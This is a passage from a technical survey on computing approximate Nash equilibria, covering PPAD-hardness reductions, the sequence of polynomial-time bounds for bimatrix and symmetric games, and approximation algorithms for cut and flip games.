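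Drawing these samples requires already having an equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees that an exhaustive search will succeed. Each player has at most N^k lists, so there are at most N^(24 ln N/ε²) pairs to try. Checking a pair is fast, so for constant ε the running time is quasi-polynomial. According to Lipton and colleagues, this was the first algorithm for ε-NE known to take less than exponential time.

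For N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives k = 16,579, so each player needs at most 1.7 per cent of her actions. Squaring the number of actions to 10¹² only doubles k. With a million actions, the search is still hopeless in practice, because there are about 10^73,550 pairs of lists. The obvious method for exact equilibria solves a linear program for every pair of supports (a support is the set of actions a player uses), and there are about 10^602,060 such pairs. In a game with 1,000 actions, trying all supports is faster, because k is 8,290, more than the number of actions.

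The theorem extends to m players with lists of length 3m² ln(m²N)/ε², so the search remains quasi-polynomial for any fixed number of players. Some three-player games have only irrational equilibria, but the search still works because the probabilities in a k-uniform strategy are always multiples of 1/k. The sampled strategies also give each player nearly the same payoff as the equilibrium they came from, so the search approximates the payoffs of every equilibrium, including the best one for the players as a group.

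### From paths to fixed points

Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1991, largely to classify the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, first proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, for games with four or more players, and two independent papers soon extended the proof to three. Within months, Chen and Deng proved that the two-player case is PPAD-complete as well. Many had expected that case to be easier, because two-player games with rational payoffs always have equilibria with rational probabilities, and Daskalakis and his co-authors had conjectured a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, extended the proof to approximate equilibria.

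All these proofs turn an End-of-Line instance into a fixed-point problem, then into a system of arithmetic gates, and finally into a game. The fixed-point problem comes from Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous function from a cube to itself maps some point to itself. A discrete version colours the points of a grid according to the direction in which the function moves them. In one dimension, the left end of an interval can only move right and the right end can only move left. If points that move right are blue and the others are red, two neighbouring grid points have different colours, and the function has a fixed point between them. In d dimensions there are d + 1 colours, and similar boundary conditions ensure that some small cube of the grid has corners of every colour.

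In one dimension, binary search finds the change of colour quickly. In two or more dimensions, the problem is PPAD-complete if a circuit computes the colours and the sides of the grid are exponentially long. The reduction lays out the paths of the End-of-Line graph as thin curves through the grid and colours the grid so that all the colours meet only at path ends other than the given one.

### Arithmetic with mixed strategies

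The game must now compute the colour of a point, and its equilibria must correspond to places where all the colours meet. In the journal version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) first build a graphical game in which each player has two actions, 0 and 1. The probability that a player chooses 1 represents a number. Small groups of players, called gadgets, perform arithmetic on these numbers.

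*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) writes out the gadget that multiplies by a constant. The version that halves a number has an input player u, an output player v and a helper w. Player v earns 1 if her action differs from w's, and 0 otherwise. If w plays 0, w earns 1/2 when u plays 1. If w plays 1, w earns 1 when v plays 1.

Suppose u plays 1 with probability 0.6, and let p be the probability that v plays 1. Then w's expected payoff is 0.3 from action 0 and p from action 1. If p were above 0.3, w would always play 1, so v would always play 0 and p would be 0. If p were below 0.3, w would always play 0, so v would always play 1 and p would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p is exactly 0.3. By the same reasoning, p is within ε of 0.3 in an ε-WSNE.

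Other gadgets add, subtract, compare numbers and perform logical operations. Together they form a generalized circuit that takes a point, computes where the function moves it, and feeds the result back in as the input. The circuit's values can be consistent only if the function hardly moves the point.

The comparison gadget outputs 1 if its first input is larger and 0 if its second is larger, but it can unavoidably output anything if they are equal. The circuit needs comparisons to read the binary digits of a coordinate, so it can compute a meaningless colour for a point on the border between two grid cells. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore evaluate the function on a tiny lattice of many points around each point and average the results, so that the few points on a border have little effect.

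The reduction must next turn this large graphical game into a game with few players. Chen and colleagues skip the graphical game and encode a generalized circuit with K nodes directly in a two-player game, where each player has 2K actions, two for each node. If both players choose an action from the same pair, the first player wins 2K³ from the second. If the first player used one pair too often, the second would avoid it, and the first would then have no reason to play it. Both players must therefore give every pair a total probability within 1/K³ of 1/K. The probability of the first action in a pair can still vary between 0 and about 1/K, and the first player's probability for that action represents the number at the node.

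Additional payoffs of at most 1 enforce the gates. For an addition gate with inputs a and b and output c, the second player earns an extra a + b from her first action in the output pair and an extra c from her second. The first player earns an extra 1 for matching the second player's choice within that pair.

If c exceeds a + b by more than ε, the second player never uses the first action of the pair. The first player then never uses her own first action, so c is 0, a contradiction. If c is less than a + b by more than ε, both players use only the first action, and c is at its maximum of about 1/K. The gate therefore computes a + b, capped at 1/K, with an error of at most ε.

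### Why an inverse polynomial error is small enough

The first hardness proofs required ε to be exponentially small. A three-dimensional grid with 2³⁰⁰ cells has about 2¹⁰⁰ points on each side, so a probability must be accurate to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to identify a coordinate. Chen and colleagues avoid needing such accuracy by folding a long side of the grid back and forth, which shortens it and adds a dimension, and repeating this until every side has eight points. A grid with 2³⁰⁰ cells then has about 100 dimensions, and three binary digits are enough for each coordinate.

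Averaging over a lattice is impossible in so many dimensions, since even two points per dimension would give 2¹⁰⁰ points. Chen and colleagues instead use d³ points on a short diagonal line, where d is the number of dimensions. The line is so short that each coordinate comes close to a cell border at most once, so at most d points have unreliable colours. For d = 100, that is at most 100 points out of a million. Each colour stands for a movement in a certain direction, and these movements can cancel out only if all d + 1 colours occur among the reliable points.

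The circuit then tolerates an error of 1/K³ at each gate, where K is polynomial in the size of the original instance. Rescaling the payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 shrinks the permitted error by another polynomial factor. The gates also need an ε-WSNE, while the theorem concerns the weaker ε-NE. Chen and colleagues close this gap by showing how to turn any (ε²/8)-NE of a two-player game into an ε-WSNE:

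1. In an (ε²/8)-NE, the actions that fall short of a player's best response by at least ε/2 have a total probability of at most ε/4. Otherwise she could gain more than ε²/8 by dropping them.
2. Removing these actions and scaling up the remaining probabilities changes the opponent's expected payoff from any action by at most ε/4.
3. The difference between two of her payoffs therefore changes by at most ε/2, so every action still in use is within ε of the best.

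After this conversion, finding a (2/N¹²)-NE of a game with N actions is PPAD-complete. Adding useless actions gives the same result for ε = N^(−c) with any constant c > 0, because N grows while the permitted error stays the same. For c = 0.01 and a million actions, N^(−c) is 0.87, an error at which the problem is easy. It falls below 0.1 only when N exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. But it eventually falls below every positive constant, so the theorem does not show that the problem is hard for any fixed ε.

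The conversion also means that if either definition has a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε, so does the other. It does not show that the two definitions have the same threshold, because it requires a 0.00125-NE to produce a 0.1-WSNE.

### No algorithm polynomial in both N and 1/ε

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme would find an ε-NE in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε. With ε = 1/N, it would solve a PPAD-complete problem in time polynomial in N, so no such scheme exists unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. In particular, the sampling algorithm's running time has 1/ε² in the exponent, and this is unlikely to improve to a polynomial dependence on 1/ε.

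Random noise, which makes local search fast in cut games on complete graphs, does not help here. If we change every payoff by at most σ and find an exact equilibrium of the new game, no player can gain more than 2σ by deviating from it in the original game. An algorithm that solved noisy games in time polynomial in N and 1/σ would therefore give a randomised version of the scheme just excluded. Chen and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. However, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta had found an algorithm that is fast on average for games whose payoffs are entirely random.

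Exact equilibria are easy to find in some special classes of games. If the two players' payoffs always add to zero, linear programming finds one. Lipton and colleagues showed that if both payoff matrices have rank at most r, some exact equilibrium uses at most r + 1 actions per player, so for fixed r a computer can find one in polynomial time by trying all supports up to that size. But many simple-looking games remain hard at inverse polynomial error, including games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and games whose matrices have at most ten nonzero entries in each row and column.

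### Why hardness at constant error needs another assumption

Finding an ε-NE at constant ε is almost certainly not PPAD-complete, because of the sampling algorithm. If a polynomial-time reduction turned every End-of-Line instance of size s into a two-player game with N ≤ s^c actions, the algorithm's N^(O(log N))-step search would solve End-of-Line in s^(O(log s)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial in s.

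Few researchers believe that End-of-Line has such a fast algorithm. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that an algorithm that can only evaluate a function at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations to find a discrete fixed point, even in two dimensions. An algorithm for End-of-Line could also examine the circuits that describe the graph, but *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* notes that general circuits seem hard for polynomial-time algorithms to analyse.

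This argument rules out one method of proof but leaves open whether the problem is hard. In 2007 it was still possible that no threshold existed. This would follow from a conjecture by Chen and colleagues that an ε-NE can be found in time N^(k + 1/ε^c) for some constants k and c. Polynomial-time algorithms were already known for ε = 1/2.

A reduction that refutes the conjecture has to produce games of more than polynomial size. Suppose a problem of size s takes about 2^s steps, and a reduction turns it into a game with N = 2^√s actions. Then log₂ N = √s, so N^(log₂ N) = 2^s. An algorithm that solved the game much faster than N^(log₂ N) would solve the original problem in far fewer than 2^s steps. But writing down the game already takes 2^√s steps, so the proof needs PPAD-ETH or a similar assumption. Babichenko and colleagues proposed a reduction of this size in 2015, but it depended on a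 further conjecture. Rubinstein's 2016 theorem removed the need for that conjecture.

The obstacle also depends on the error being additive and the number of players being fixed. Sampling changes payoffs by a small additive amount, which can be a large relative change when payoffs are close to zero. Daskalakis later proved PPAD-completeness at constant error for a multiplicative version of ε-WSNE in two-player games. With m players, the search must combine m lists whose length grows like m², so it is no longer quasi-polynomial when m grows with the size of the game. Ordinary PPAD-hardness at constant error is therefore possible in graphical games.

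## Since 2006: how small an error can be guaranteed for two players

In 2006 Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis published a simple algorithm that finds a 3/4-NE of any bimatrix game. It finds the cell of the payoff table with the row player's largest payoff and the cell with the column player's largest payoff. The row player tosses a coin to choose between the rows of these two cells, and the column player tosses another to choose between their columns. The cell with a player's largest payoff comes up with probability at least 1/4, so her expected payoff is at least a quarter of that largest payoff, and her regret is at most 3/4.

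Later algorithms have lowered the guaranteed error to about 0.309:

| Year | Guaranteed error | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 | mix the cells with the largest payoffs |
| 2006 | 0.5 | mix an arbitrary row with a best response |
| 2007 | 0.38197 | sampling and linear programming |
| 2007 | 0.36392 | start from an auxiliary zero-sum game |
| 2007 | 0.3393 | descend on the larger regret |
| 2022 | 0.3333 | the same descent with an extra best response |
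| 2026 | 0.30954 | the same descent followed by more linear programs |
| 2026 | 0.30919 | a refinement of the 0.30954 result |

Li and Li (2026) published the 0.30954 algorithm in October in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. The last entry comes from a preprint by Davit Gondauri. In November, *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) listed it as the best result for two players. For any fixed δ > 0, the algorithms from 0.3393 downwards guarantee the stated error plus δ in polynomial time.

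### One half from two best responses

The 1/2 algorithm, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, finds only two best responses. In the game below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.0, 1.0 |

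1. Pick any row, for example Top.
2. Find the column player's best response to it. This is Centre, which earns her 0.9.
3. Find the row player's best response to Centre. This is Bottom, which earns her 0.9, while Top earns her only 0.1.
4. Let the row player choose between Top and Bottom with equal probability, and let the column player choose Centre.

The row player now expects 0.5 and could get 0.9 by playing Bottom, so her regret is 0.4. The column player expects 0.55 from Centre but could get 0.7 from Left or 0.65 from Right, so her regret is 0.15. The larger regret is 0.4, so the profile is a 0.4-NE.

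In any game, the row player's regret is half the difference between her two rows' payoffs against the chosen column, so it is at most 1/2. It would be exactly 1/2 if Top gave her 0 and Bottom gave her 1 against Centre. The chosen column is a best response to the first row, so the column player can gain nothing by switching when that row is played. Switching can gain at most 1 against the other row, which is played half the time, so the column player's regret is also at most 1/2.

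The column player's regret in the example is much smaller than the 0.4 this argument suggests, which is half of the 0.8 she could gain against Bottom alone by switching from Centre to Right. Right does poorly against Top, and no column does well enough against both rows to gain her more than 0.15. The newest algorithms use this effect.

### Why smaller errors need more actions

The 1/2 algorithm uses at most two actions for one player and one for the other. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi proved that guaranteeing an error below 1/2 requires the players to use more actions as the game grows, roughly log N when each player has N actions available.

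Random games show why. Suppose we fill a 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 table with zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin for each cell. The row player earns the number in the cell, and the column player earns 1 minus that number. For any 12 columns, a given row has ones in all of them with probability 1/4096, so we expect about 244 such rows, and the probability that there are none is about e⁻²⁴⁴. There are only about e¹⁴⁶ ways to choose 12 columns, so almost certainly every choice has some row with ones in all 12. Likewise, every choice of 12 rows almost certainly has some column with zeros in all 12.

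If each player in such a game uses at most 12 actions, either player could earn 1 by deviating. Their current payoffs add up to 1, so their regrets also add up to 1, and at least one of them has a regret of 1/2 or more.

The sampling theorem of Lipton and colleagues shows that, for any fixed error below 1/2, log N is the right support size up to a constant factor. A polynomial-time algorithm has to find supports this large without searching through them all, which linear programming can do. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou used it in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* to reach an error of 0.382.

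### 0.382 from a zero-sum game

Bosse, Byrka and Markakis, in *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, obtained the same constant with a single linear program. They start from an auxiliary game in which each player's payoff is her original payoff minus her opponent's. This game is zero-sum, so linear programming finds an equilibrium (x, y).

In the original game, suppose the row player has the larger regret, g, at (x, y). Let r be her best response to y. Switching from x to r raises her original payoff by g but cannot raise her payoff in the auxiliary game, where x is optimal. The switch must therefore raise the column player's original payoff by at least g. The column player then earns at least g at (r, y), so her regret there is at most 1 − g, while the row player's regret is zero.

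The column player can now lower her own regret by allowing the row player's to rise. If she plays a best response to r with probability q and y otherwise, her regret is at most (1 − q)(1 − g) and the row player's is at most q. The two bounds are equal when q = (1 − g)/(2 − g). The algorithm returns the better of this profile and (x, y), so its error is at most the smaller of g and (1 − g)/(2 − g). The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at g = (3 − √5)/2, so the error is at most about 0.38197. Bosse and colleagues tuned the method and reduced this bound to 0.36392.

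### Descending on the larger regret

The larger of the two players' regrets is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. Tsaknakis and Spirakis tried to minimise it directly, by starting at any profile and repeating three steps:

1. Make the two regrets equal without raising the larger one. For example, the player with the larger regret can shift probability towards a best response. Her regret falls steadily to zero as she does so, and it must meet the other player's on the way.
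2. Solve a linear program to find the direction in which a small change of both strategies lowers the larger regret fastest.
3. If such a direction exists, take a step and start again. If no direction lowers the larger regret, stop.

The descent ends at a stationary point, which may be far from an equilibrium because the function can have local minima. The dual solution of the last linear program proves that no direction decreases the function, and it also supplies new strategies. Call the stationary strategies x and y, and let g be each player's regret there. The dual solution consists of a strategy w for the row player that is a best response to y, a strategy z for the column player that is a best response to x, and weights ρ for the row player and 1 − ρ for the column player, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

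Suppose only the column player moves, from y towards z. Her regret falls at rate g, because z is a best response. The row player's regret changes at the rate U₁(w, z) − U₁(x, z) − g. At a stationary point, the weighted sum of these two rates cannot be negative, which gives

g ≤ ρ · [U₁(w, z) − U₁(x, z)].

If only the row player moves, the same argument gives

g ≤ (1 − ρ) · [U₂(w, z) − U₂(w, y)].

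Payoff differences are at most 1, so g is at most ρ and at most 1 − ρ, which makes a stationary point already a 1/2-NE. Payoffs are non-negative, so at the profile (w, z) the row player earns at least g/ρ and the column player at least g/(1 − ρ). If g is large, both players have high payoffs at (w, z), so neither can gain much by deviating.

With equal weights, both players earn at least 2g at (w, z), so their regrets are at most 1 − 2g. Either g is at most 1/3, or 1 − 2g is less than 1/3, so one of the two profiles is a 1/3-NE.

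Unequal weights make the bound slightly worse. If ρ is above 1/2, the regret bounds at (w, z) are A = 1 − g/ρ for the row player and B = 1 − g/(1 − ρ), which is smaller, for the column player. To balance them, the column player plays y instead of z with probability q. This lowers the row player's regret to at most (1 − q)A, because w is a best response to y, and raises the column player's to at most (1 − q)B + q. Choosing q to make these bounds equal gives A/(1 + A − B) for both. The worst weight is ρ ≈ 0.58, where this value and g are both 0.3393.

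### A game in which the descent stops too early

Li and Li cite a proof that 0.3393 is the exact worst case of this algorithm, so a sharper analysis cannot improve it. The following game, with rounded payoffs, is an example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.439 | 0, 0.439 |
| Middle | 0.439, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.813 |
| Bottom | 0.439, 0 | 0.583, 1 | 0.583, 0.813 |

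Middle and Centre form an equilibrium in which both players earn the maximum of 1. At Top and Left they earn 0.1 each, and each could get 0.439 by deviating alone, so each has a regret of 0.339. If the players shift probability towards Middle and Centre at the same rate, their regrets rise to about 0.378 a quarter of the way there, then fall to zero. No other direction lowers the larger regret at first either, so Top and Left form a stationary point.

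The linear program can return Bottom and Right as the dual strategies, with ρ ≈ 0.58. The regrets there are 0.417 and 0.187, and the best mixture of the kind described above reduces the larger one only to 0.339. Middle and Centre are also valid dual strategies and would solve the game at once, but the algorithm may not find them.

In 2022 Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis improved the guarantee to 1/3. They kept the descent and, in the difficult cases, added a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's stationary and dual strategies. In this game the row player's new strategy would be Middle, which earns 0.72 against an equal mixture of Left and Right, while Bottom earns 0.51. Their algorithm's worst-case error is exactly 1/3.

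### Below one third

Li and Li use the same descent and then add five optimisation steps. Each of the first four fixes one player's strategy and solves a linear program for the opponent's strategy that minimises the larger regret. The program's dual solution also gives a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. The first two steps fix the players' dual strategies from the descent, and the next two fix the new strategies from the first two. In the fifth step, both players mix their stationary and dual strategies in the proportions that minimise the larger regret. The algorithm returns the best of the five resulting profiles.

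If we fix Bottom in the game above, the column player's best strategy is to play Centre with probability 0.71 and Left with probability 0.29, which gives both players a regret of 0.295. The new row strategy is Middle. If we fix Middle in the next round, the column player's best choice is Centre, so the algorithm finds the exact equilibrium.

The proof assumes that all five profiles have a regret above some number r and derives a contradiction. Each linear program gives an inequality that holds for every strategy of a player, so substituting the strategies that the other programs produced links the programs' results. Mixing helped in the first example, where the column player's regret was 0.15 instead of 0.4 because no column did well against both rows. Li and Li also prove a lower bound on this benefit. Eliminating the payoffs then leaves inequalities between five weights, one from the descent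 and four from the later linear programs. Exact computer arithmetic shows that these inequalities have no solution if r is above 0.30954.

At r ≈ 0.30954 the inequalities have a solution, but it need not correspond to any game. The algorithm's true worst case could therefore be lower.

This style of proof comes from LegoNE, a framework that builds algorithms out of standard operations such as "best response" and "equal mixture". LegoNE represents each operation by the inequalities that its results satisfy. It applies these to all the strategies in the algorithm, replaces every payoff and regret with a variable, and computes the largest final regret that the inequalities allow. For the 1/2 algorithm, the inequalities limit each player's final regret to half of some earlier regret, which is at most 1, so the largest final regret they allow is 1/2. The number of variables depends on the length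 of the algorithm and not on the number of actions, so one calculation covers games of every size. An earlier paper, *Automating approximation analysis for Nash equilibria algorithms in two-player games* (Deng, Li and Li, 2025), presented the first automated method for such calculations.

Li and Li used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to propose and refine the algorithm, develop the proof and write the programs that check it. They say the proof is already too complex for them to handle reliably without such help. They also tried to get below 0.3 with Codex, but prolonged work produced no certified bound.

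### Symmetric games

A bimatrix game is symmetric if the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. Every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, but finding one exactly is still PPAD-complete. Symmetry does help in finding approximate equilibria. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) shows how to guarantee any error above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

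Let U(p, q) be the payoff from playing p against q. If both players use p, each player's regret is the largest U(i, p) over all actions i, minus U(p, p). Jaillet and Farina construct a zero-sum game in which one player chooses two actions i and j, the other chooses an action k, and the first wins U(i, k) − U(k, j) from the second. Linear programming finds the value v of this game and an optimal strategy for each player.

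Let x be the optimal strategy of the player who chooses k. Then U(i, x) − U(x, j) ≤ v for all i and j. Averaging over j drawn from x gives U(i, x) − U(x, x) ≤ v, so the profile (x, x) has regret at most v in the original game.

The optimal strategy of the other player draws i from some distribution a and j from some distribution b, and it guarantees that

U(a, k) − U(k, b) ≥ v for every k.

Averaging over k drawn from a gives U(a, a) ≥ U(a, b) + v, and averaging over k drawn from b gives U(a, b) ≥ U(b, b) + v. Together these imply U(a, a) ≥ 2v, so the profile (a, a) has regret at most 1 − 2v. Since v and 1 − 2v cannot both exceed 1/3, one of the two profiles is a 1/3-NE. The descent method gives the same two bounds when the weights are equal.

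The inequality also shows that a earns at least v against every action, and the derivation of 1/3 does not use this. The improved algorithm does. It sets a target ε below 1/3 and returns (x, x) if v is at most ε. Otherwise it starts with p = a and repairs p in small steps, each with some weight α:

1. If p has regret at most ε, return (p, p).
2. Collect the actions whose payoff against p is within αε/(1 − α) of the best, and solve the zero-sum game in which both players may use only these actions and the first player earns U.
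3. If the value of this game is at least 1 − ε, the first player's optimal strategy earns at least 1 − ε against each of these actions, and therefore also against itself. No deviation earns more than 1, so both players can use this strategy with regret at most ε.
4. Otherwise, there is a mixture z of these actions against which none of them earns more than 1 − ε. Replace p by a mixture that plays p with probability 1 − α and z with probability α.

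The repair limits what a deviating player can earn. The near-best actions earn at most 1 − ε against z. The other actions might earn 1 against z, but they lose enough against p to make up for it. The repair also keeps the players' own payoff high, because z earns almost the best possible payoff against p, and p earns at least some minimum L against z. If p had regret at most R before the repair, its regret afterwards is at most

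(1 − α)²R + α(1 − ε) + α²ε − α(1 − α)L.

At the start, R is 1 − 2ε and L is ε. For ε = 0.3229 and α = 0.177, the bound on the regret falls from 0.354 to 0.3229, so one repair brings it below 1/3. Each repair multiplies L by 1 − α, so later repairs can still use part of the original guarantee. Thirteen repairs with weights 1/14, 1/15, ..., 1/26 give a 0.3-NE. With more repairs and suitable weights, the error approaches 1 − 1/√2.

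We can turn any bimatrix game into a symmetric one by letting each player choose an action for both roles and tossing a coin to assign the roles. However, a player's regret in the new game is the average of the two original regrets, so a regret of 0.293 there allows one of the original players to have a regret of 0.586. This is worse than the guarantee of the 1/2 algorithm, so this reduction does not extend the better bound for symmetric games to general games.

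### Was one third a barrier?

Before 2026 there were reasons to suspect an inapproximability threshold. The guarantee for general games had improved only from 0.3393 to 1/3 in about fifteen years, and the worst cases of both algorithms were known exactly. Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that improving the guarantee further might require a radically different and perhaps randomised method. In 2011, Kontogiannis and Spirakis had also reached 1/3 for symmetric games, using a different method based on quadratic programming.

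But nobody had proved that finding an ε-NE is hard for any ε near 1/3. Rubinstein's theorem applies only to some much smaller, unspecified constant. The 2011 work also gave reason to doubt that 1/3 was special, since solving the optimality conditions in that quadratic program exactly would give an error strictly below 1/3. The polynomial-time algorithm doesn't achieve this only because it solves them approximately.

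*A One-Saddle 1/5 Approximation Algorithm for Common-Kernel Bimatrix Games* (Gondauri, 2026) guarantees an error of at most 1/5 for a class of symmetric games. Gondauri had been looking for a hardness proof at 1/3, and these games came up as candidates for it. The algorithm uses an auxiliary zero-sum game with value v to find two profiles with regrets of at most v/3 and (1 − v)/2, and one of these bounds is always at most 1/5. This is only weak evidence about general games, because every symmetric game has an equivalent in the class with all regrets divided by three, so an error of 1/5 there corresponds to 3/5 in the original game.

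The 2026 algorithms show that 1/3 was a limit of the earlier methods. Taking the better of two profiles, with regrets of at most g and 1 − 2g, guarantees 1/3, and adding further candidate profiles lowers that bound. Li and Li started from the same stationary points as Tsaknakis and Spirakis and made better use of them, without randomness or a new kind of descent. There is no more reason to regard 0.309 as a threshold than 1/3, since it comes from one particular set of inequalities.

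### Well-supported equilibria

The best known guarantee for ε-WSNE in general bimatrix games is 1/2. Kontogiannis and Spirakis gave a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 2/3 in 2010, and later work lowered this to 0.6608 and then 0.6528. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/2 in 2023. For symmetric games, Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński came arbitrarily close to 1/2 in 2014.

The mixing steps in the algorithms for ε-NE do not work well for this stricter notion. In the first example, the row player chooses Top half the time, although against Centre it earns her 0.1 and Bottom would earn her 0.9. Her average regret is 0.4, but the profile is only a 0.8-WSNE. The conversion by Chen and colleagues does not help at these error levels, because it guarantees only a 1.57-WSNE from a 0.309-NE, and every profile is already a 1-WSNE.

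## 2010 to 2017: the first guarantees for cut and flip games

In 2010 Bhalgat and colleagues found the first polynomial-time algorithm for cut games whose guarantee does not depend on the size of the graph. For every ε > 0, it finds a (3 + ε)-approximate equilibrium. Earlier guarantees for general cut games grew with d, the largest number of neighbours of any node. For example, we can take a maximum spanning tree, the heaviest set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop, and place the nodes so that all its edges cross the cut. The tree contains a heaviest edge of every node, so each player earns at least 1/d of the total weight of her edges and can multiply her utility by at most d − 1 by switching sides. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, this factor can be as large as 998.

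### From edges to constraints

The algorithm also works for flip games, in which each move flips one true-or-false variable, just as a step in the circuit problem Flip changes one input bit. Each player controls one variable and earns the weight of every satisfied constraint that contains it. A constraint has at most k variables, and whenever it is unsatisfied, changing any one of them must satisfy it. Several familiar kinds of constraint have this property (a literal is a variable or its negation):

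| Constraint | Satisfied if |
|---|---|
| enemy edge | its two variables differ |
| friend edge | its two variables agree |
| parity | the number of true variables is odd (in the other version, even) |
| not-all-equal | its literals do not all have the same value |
| clause | at least one of its literals is true |

The constraint "a and b" does not qualify, because if both variables are false, no single change satisfies it. Cut games are the flip games that have only enemy edges. Party affiliation games have both friend and enemy edges, and players choose between two parties, wanting to join their friends and avoid their enemies. Under an older definition of party affiliation games, each player's payoff is only +1 or −1, depending on whether she is on the better side, so every approximate equilibrium is exact.

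As in cut games, the combined weight of the satisfied constraints is an exact potential. A player's total weight is the combined weight of all the constraints that contain her variable. Each of these constraints is satisfied under at least one of her two choices, so her utilities from the two choices add up to at least her total weight. After any improving move, her utility is therefore at least half her total weight.

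### Sequences of moves that take too long

The simplest way to look for a ρ-approximate equilibrium is to let players make ρ-moves until none remain. This is fast if the players have similar total weights. If n players in a cut game have total weights between 1 and M, every (1 + ε)-move raises the weight of the cut by at least ε/(2 + ε). The cut weighs at most nM, so there are at most nM(2 + ε)/ε moves. With 100 players, M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 21,000 moves.

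The bound is useless if M is exponentially large, and Bhalgat and colleagues constructed cut games in which the process takes exponentially many moves. Their game simulates an n-bit binary counter. Each bit consists of four players, and two more players, joined by an extremely heavy edge, fix which side is left and which is right. If the counter starts at 1, every sequence of (1 + ε)-moves must pass through states that represent 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 2ⁿ − 1 before it can reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium, although the players can move in different orders between these states.

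The theorem requires ε to be below 1/(2n), so the factor must approach 1 as the counter grows. Each bit contains a player who must respond to a signal from any higher bit. If m players can each send her a signal along an edge of weight W, her total weight is at least mW, and a single signal changes at most a fraction 1/m of it. For ρ = 1.01, the largest permitted counter has 49 bits and 198 players, and it passes through 2⁴⁸ of the states described above, or about 280 trillion. But for a fixed ρ, the theorem does not give an infinite family of games in which the length of the sequence grows exponentially. *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin, 2014) describes the theorem as covering every factor below 21/20, but this is the limit for the theorem's smallest counter, which has ten bits.

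### Heavy cuts that are far from equilibrium

An approximation algorithm for the maximum cut does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium. As in the triangle with an extra edge of weight 1000, a nearly maximum cut can leave a light player with much to gain, and the factor by which that player could improve can be unbounded. Suppose a graph consists of an edge of weight 1000, which is in the cut, and a separate edge of weight 1, which is not. The cut has 99.9 per cent of the greatest possible weight, but the two players on the light edge earn nothing, and either could earn 1 by switching sides. The state is therefore not a ρ-approximate equilibrium for any ρ.

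Players' own moves can quickly produce a heavy cut. In *Convergence and Approximation in Potential Games*, Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos proved that if every player moves once, in random order, to whichever side is better for her, the expected weight of the resulting cut is at least an eighth of the maximum. They also found exponentially long sequences of best responses that give every player regular turns and still end in a poor cut. If players switch only when this multiplies their utility by at least 1 + ε, one round in any order reaches a constant fraction of the maximum. In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues showed that polynomially many such moves lead to a cut within a factor of 2 + ε of the maximum if every player regularly gets a chance to move.

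Every approximate equilibrium is a fairly heavy cut, although these heavy cuts need not be approximate equilibria. In a ρ-approximate equilibrium of a cut game, every player earns at least 1/(1 + ρ) of the total weight of her edges. Summing over all players shows that the cut contains at least the same fraction of the total edge weight in the graph. For a 3-approximate equilibrium, this fraction is a quarter.

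### Processing the players in layers

Bhalgat and colleagues avoid long sequences by letting players of similar total weight move among themselves. They sort the n players into layers so that total weights within a layer differ by a factor of at most 3n. They then shift a player down one layer whenever more than half of her total weight is on edges to lower layers. When no such player remains, every player has at least half of her total weight on edges to her own layer or higher ones.

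The adjustment would be useless if players could sink through many layers, because very different players would then end up together. In fact, nobody moves down more than once:

1. Suppose a player starts in a layer whose lower limit is B, so that her total weight is at least B. The layer below has the lower limit B/(3n).
2. At most n players start below that limit, and each has a total weight of less than B/(3n). The edges that cross the lower boundary of that layer therefore weigh at most B/3 altogether.
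3. When someone moves down across this boundary, more than half of her total weight stops crossing it and less than half starts to cross it. The weight that crosses it never increases.
4. After the player has moved down once, she has at most B/3 on edges to lower layers. This is less than half of her total weight, so she stays.

Total weights within a layer therefore differ by a factor of at most 9n². The algorithm goes through the layers from top to bottom. In each layer, the players make (1 + ε/2)-moves until no such moves remain, counting only their edges to their own layer and to higher layers. The algorithm then fixes their choices and continues with the next layer. Each layer takes O(n³/ε) moves.

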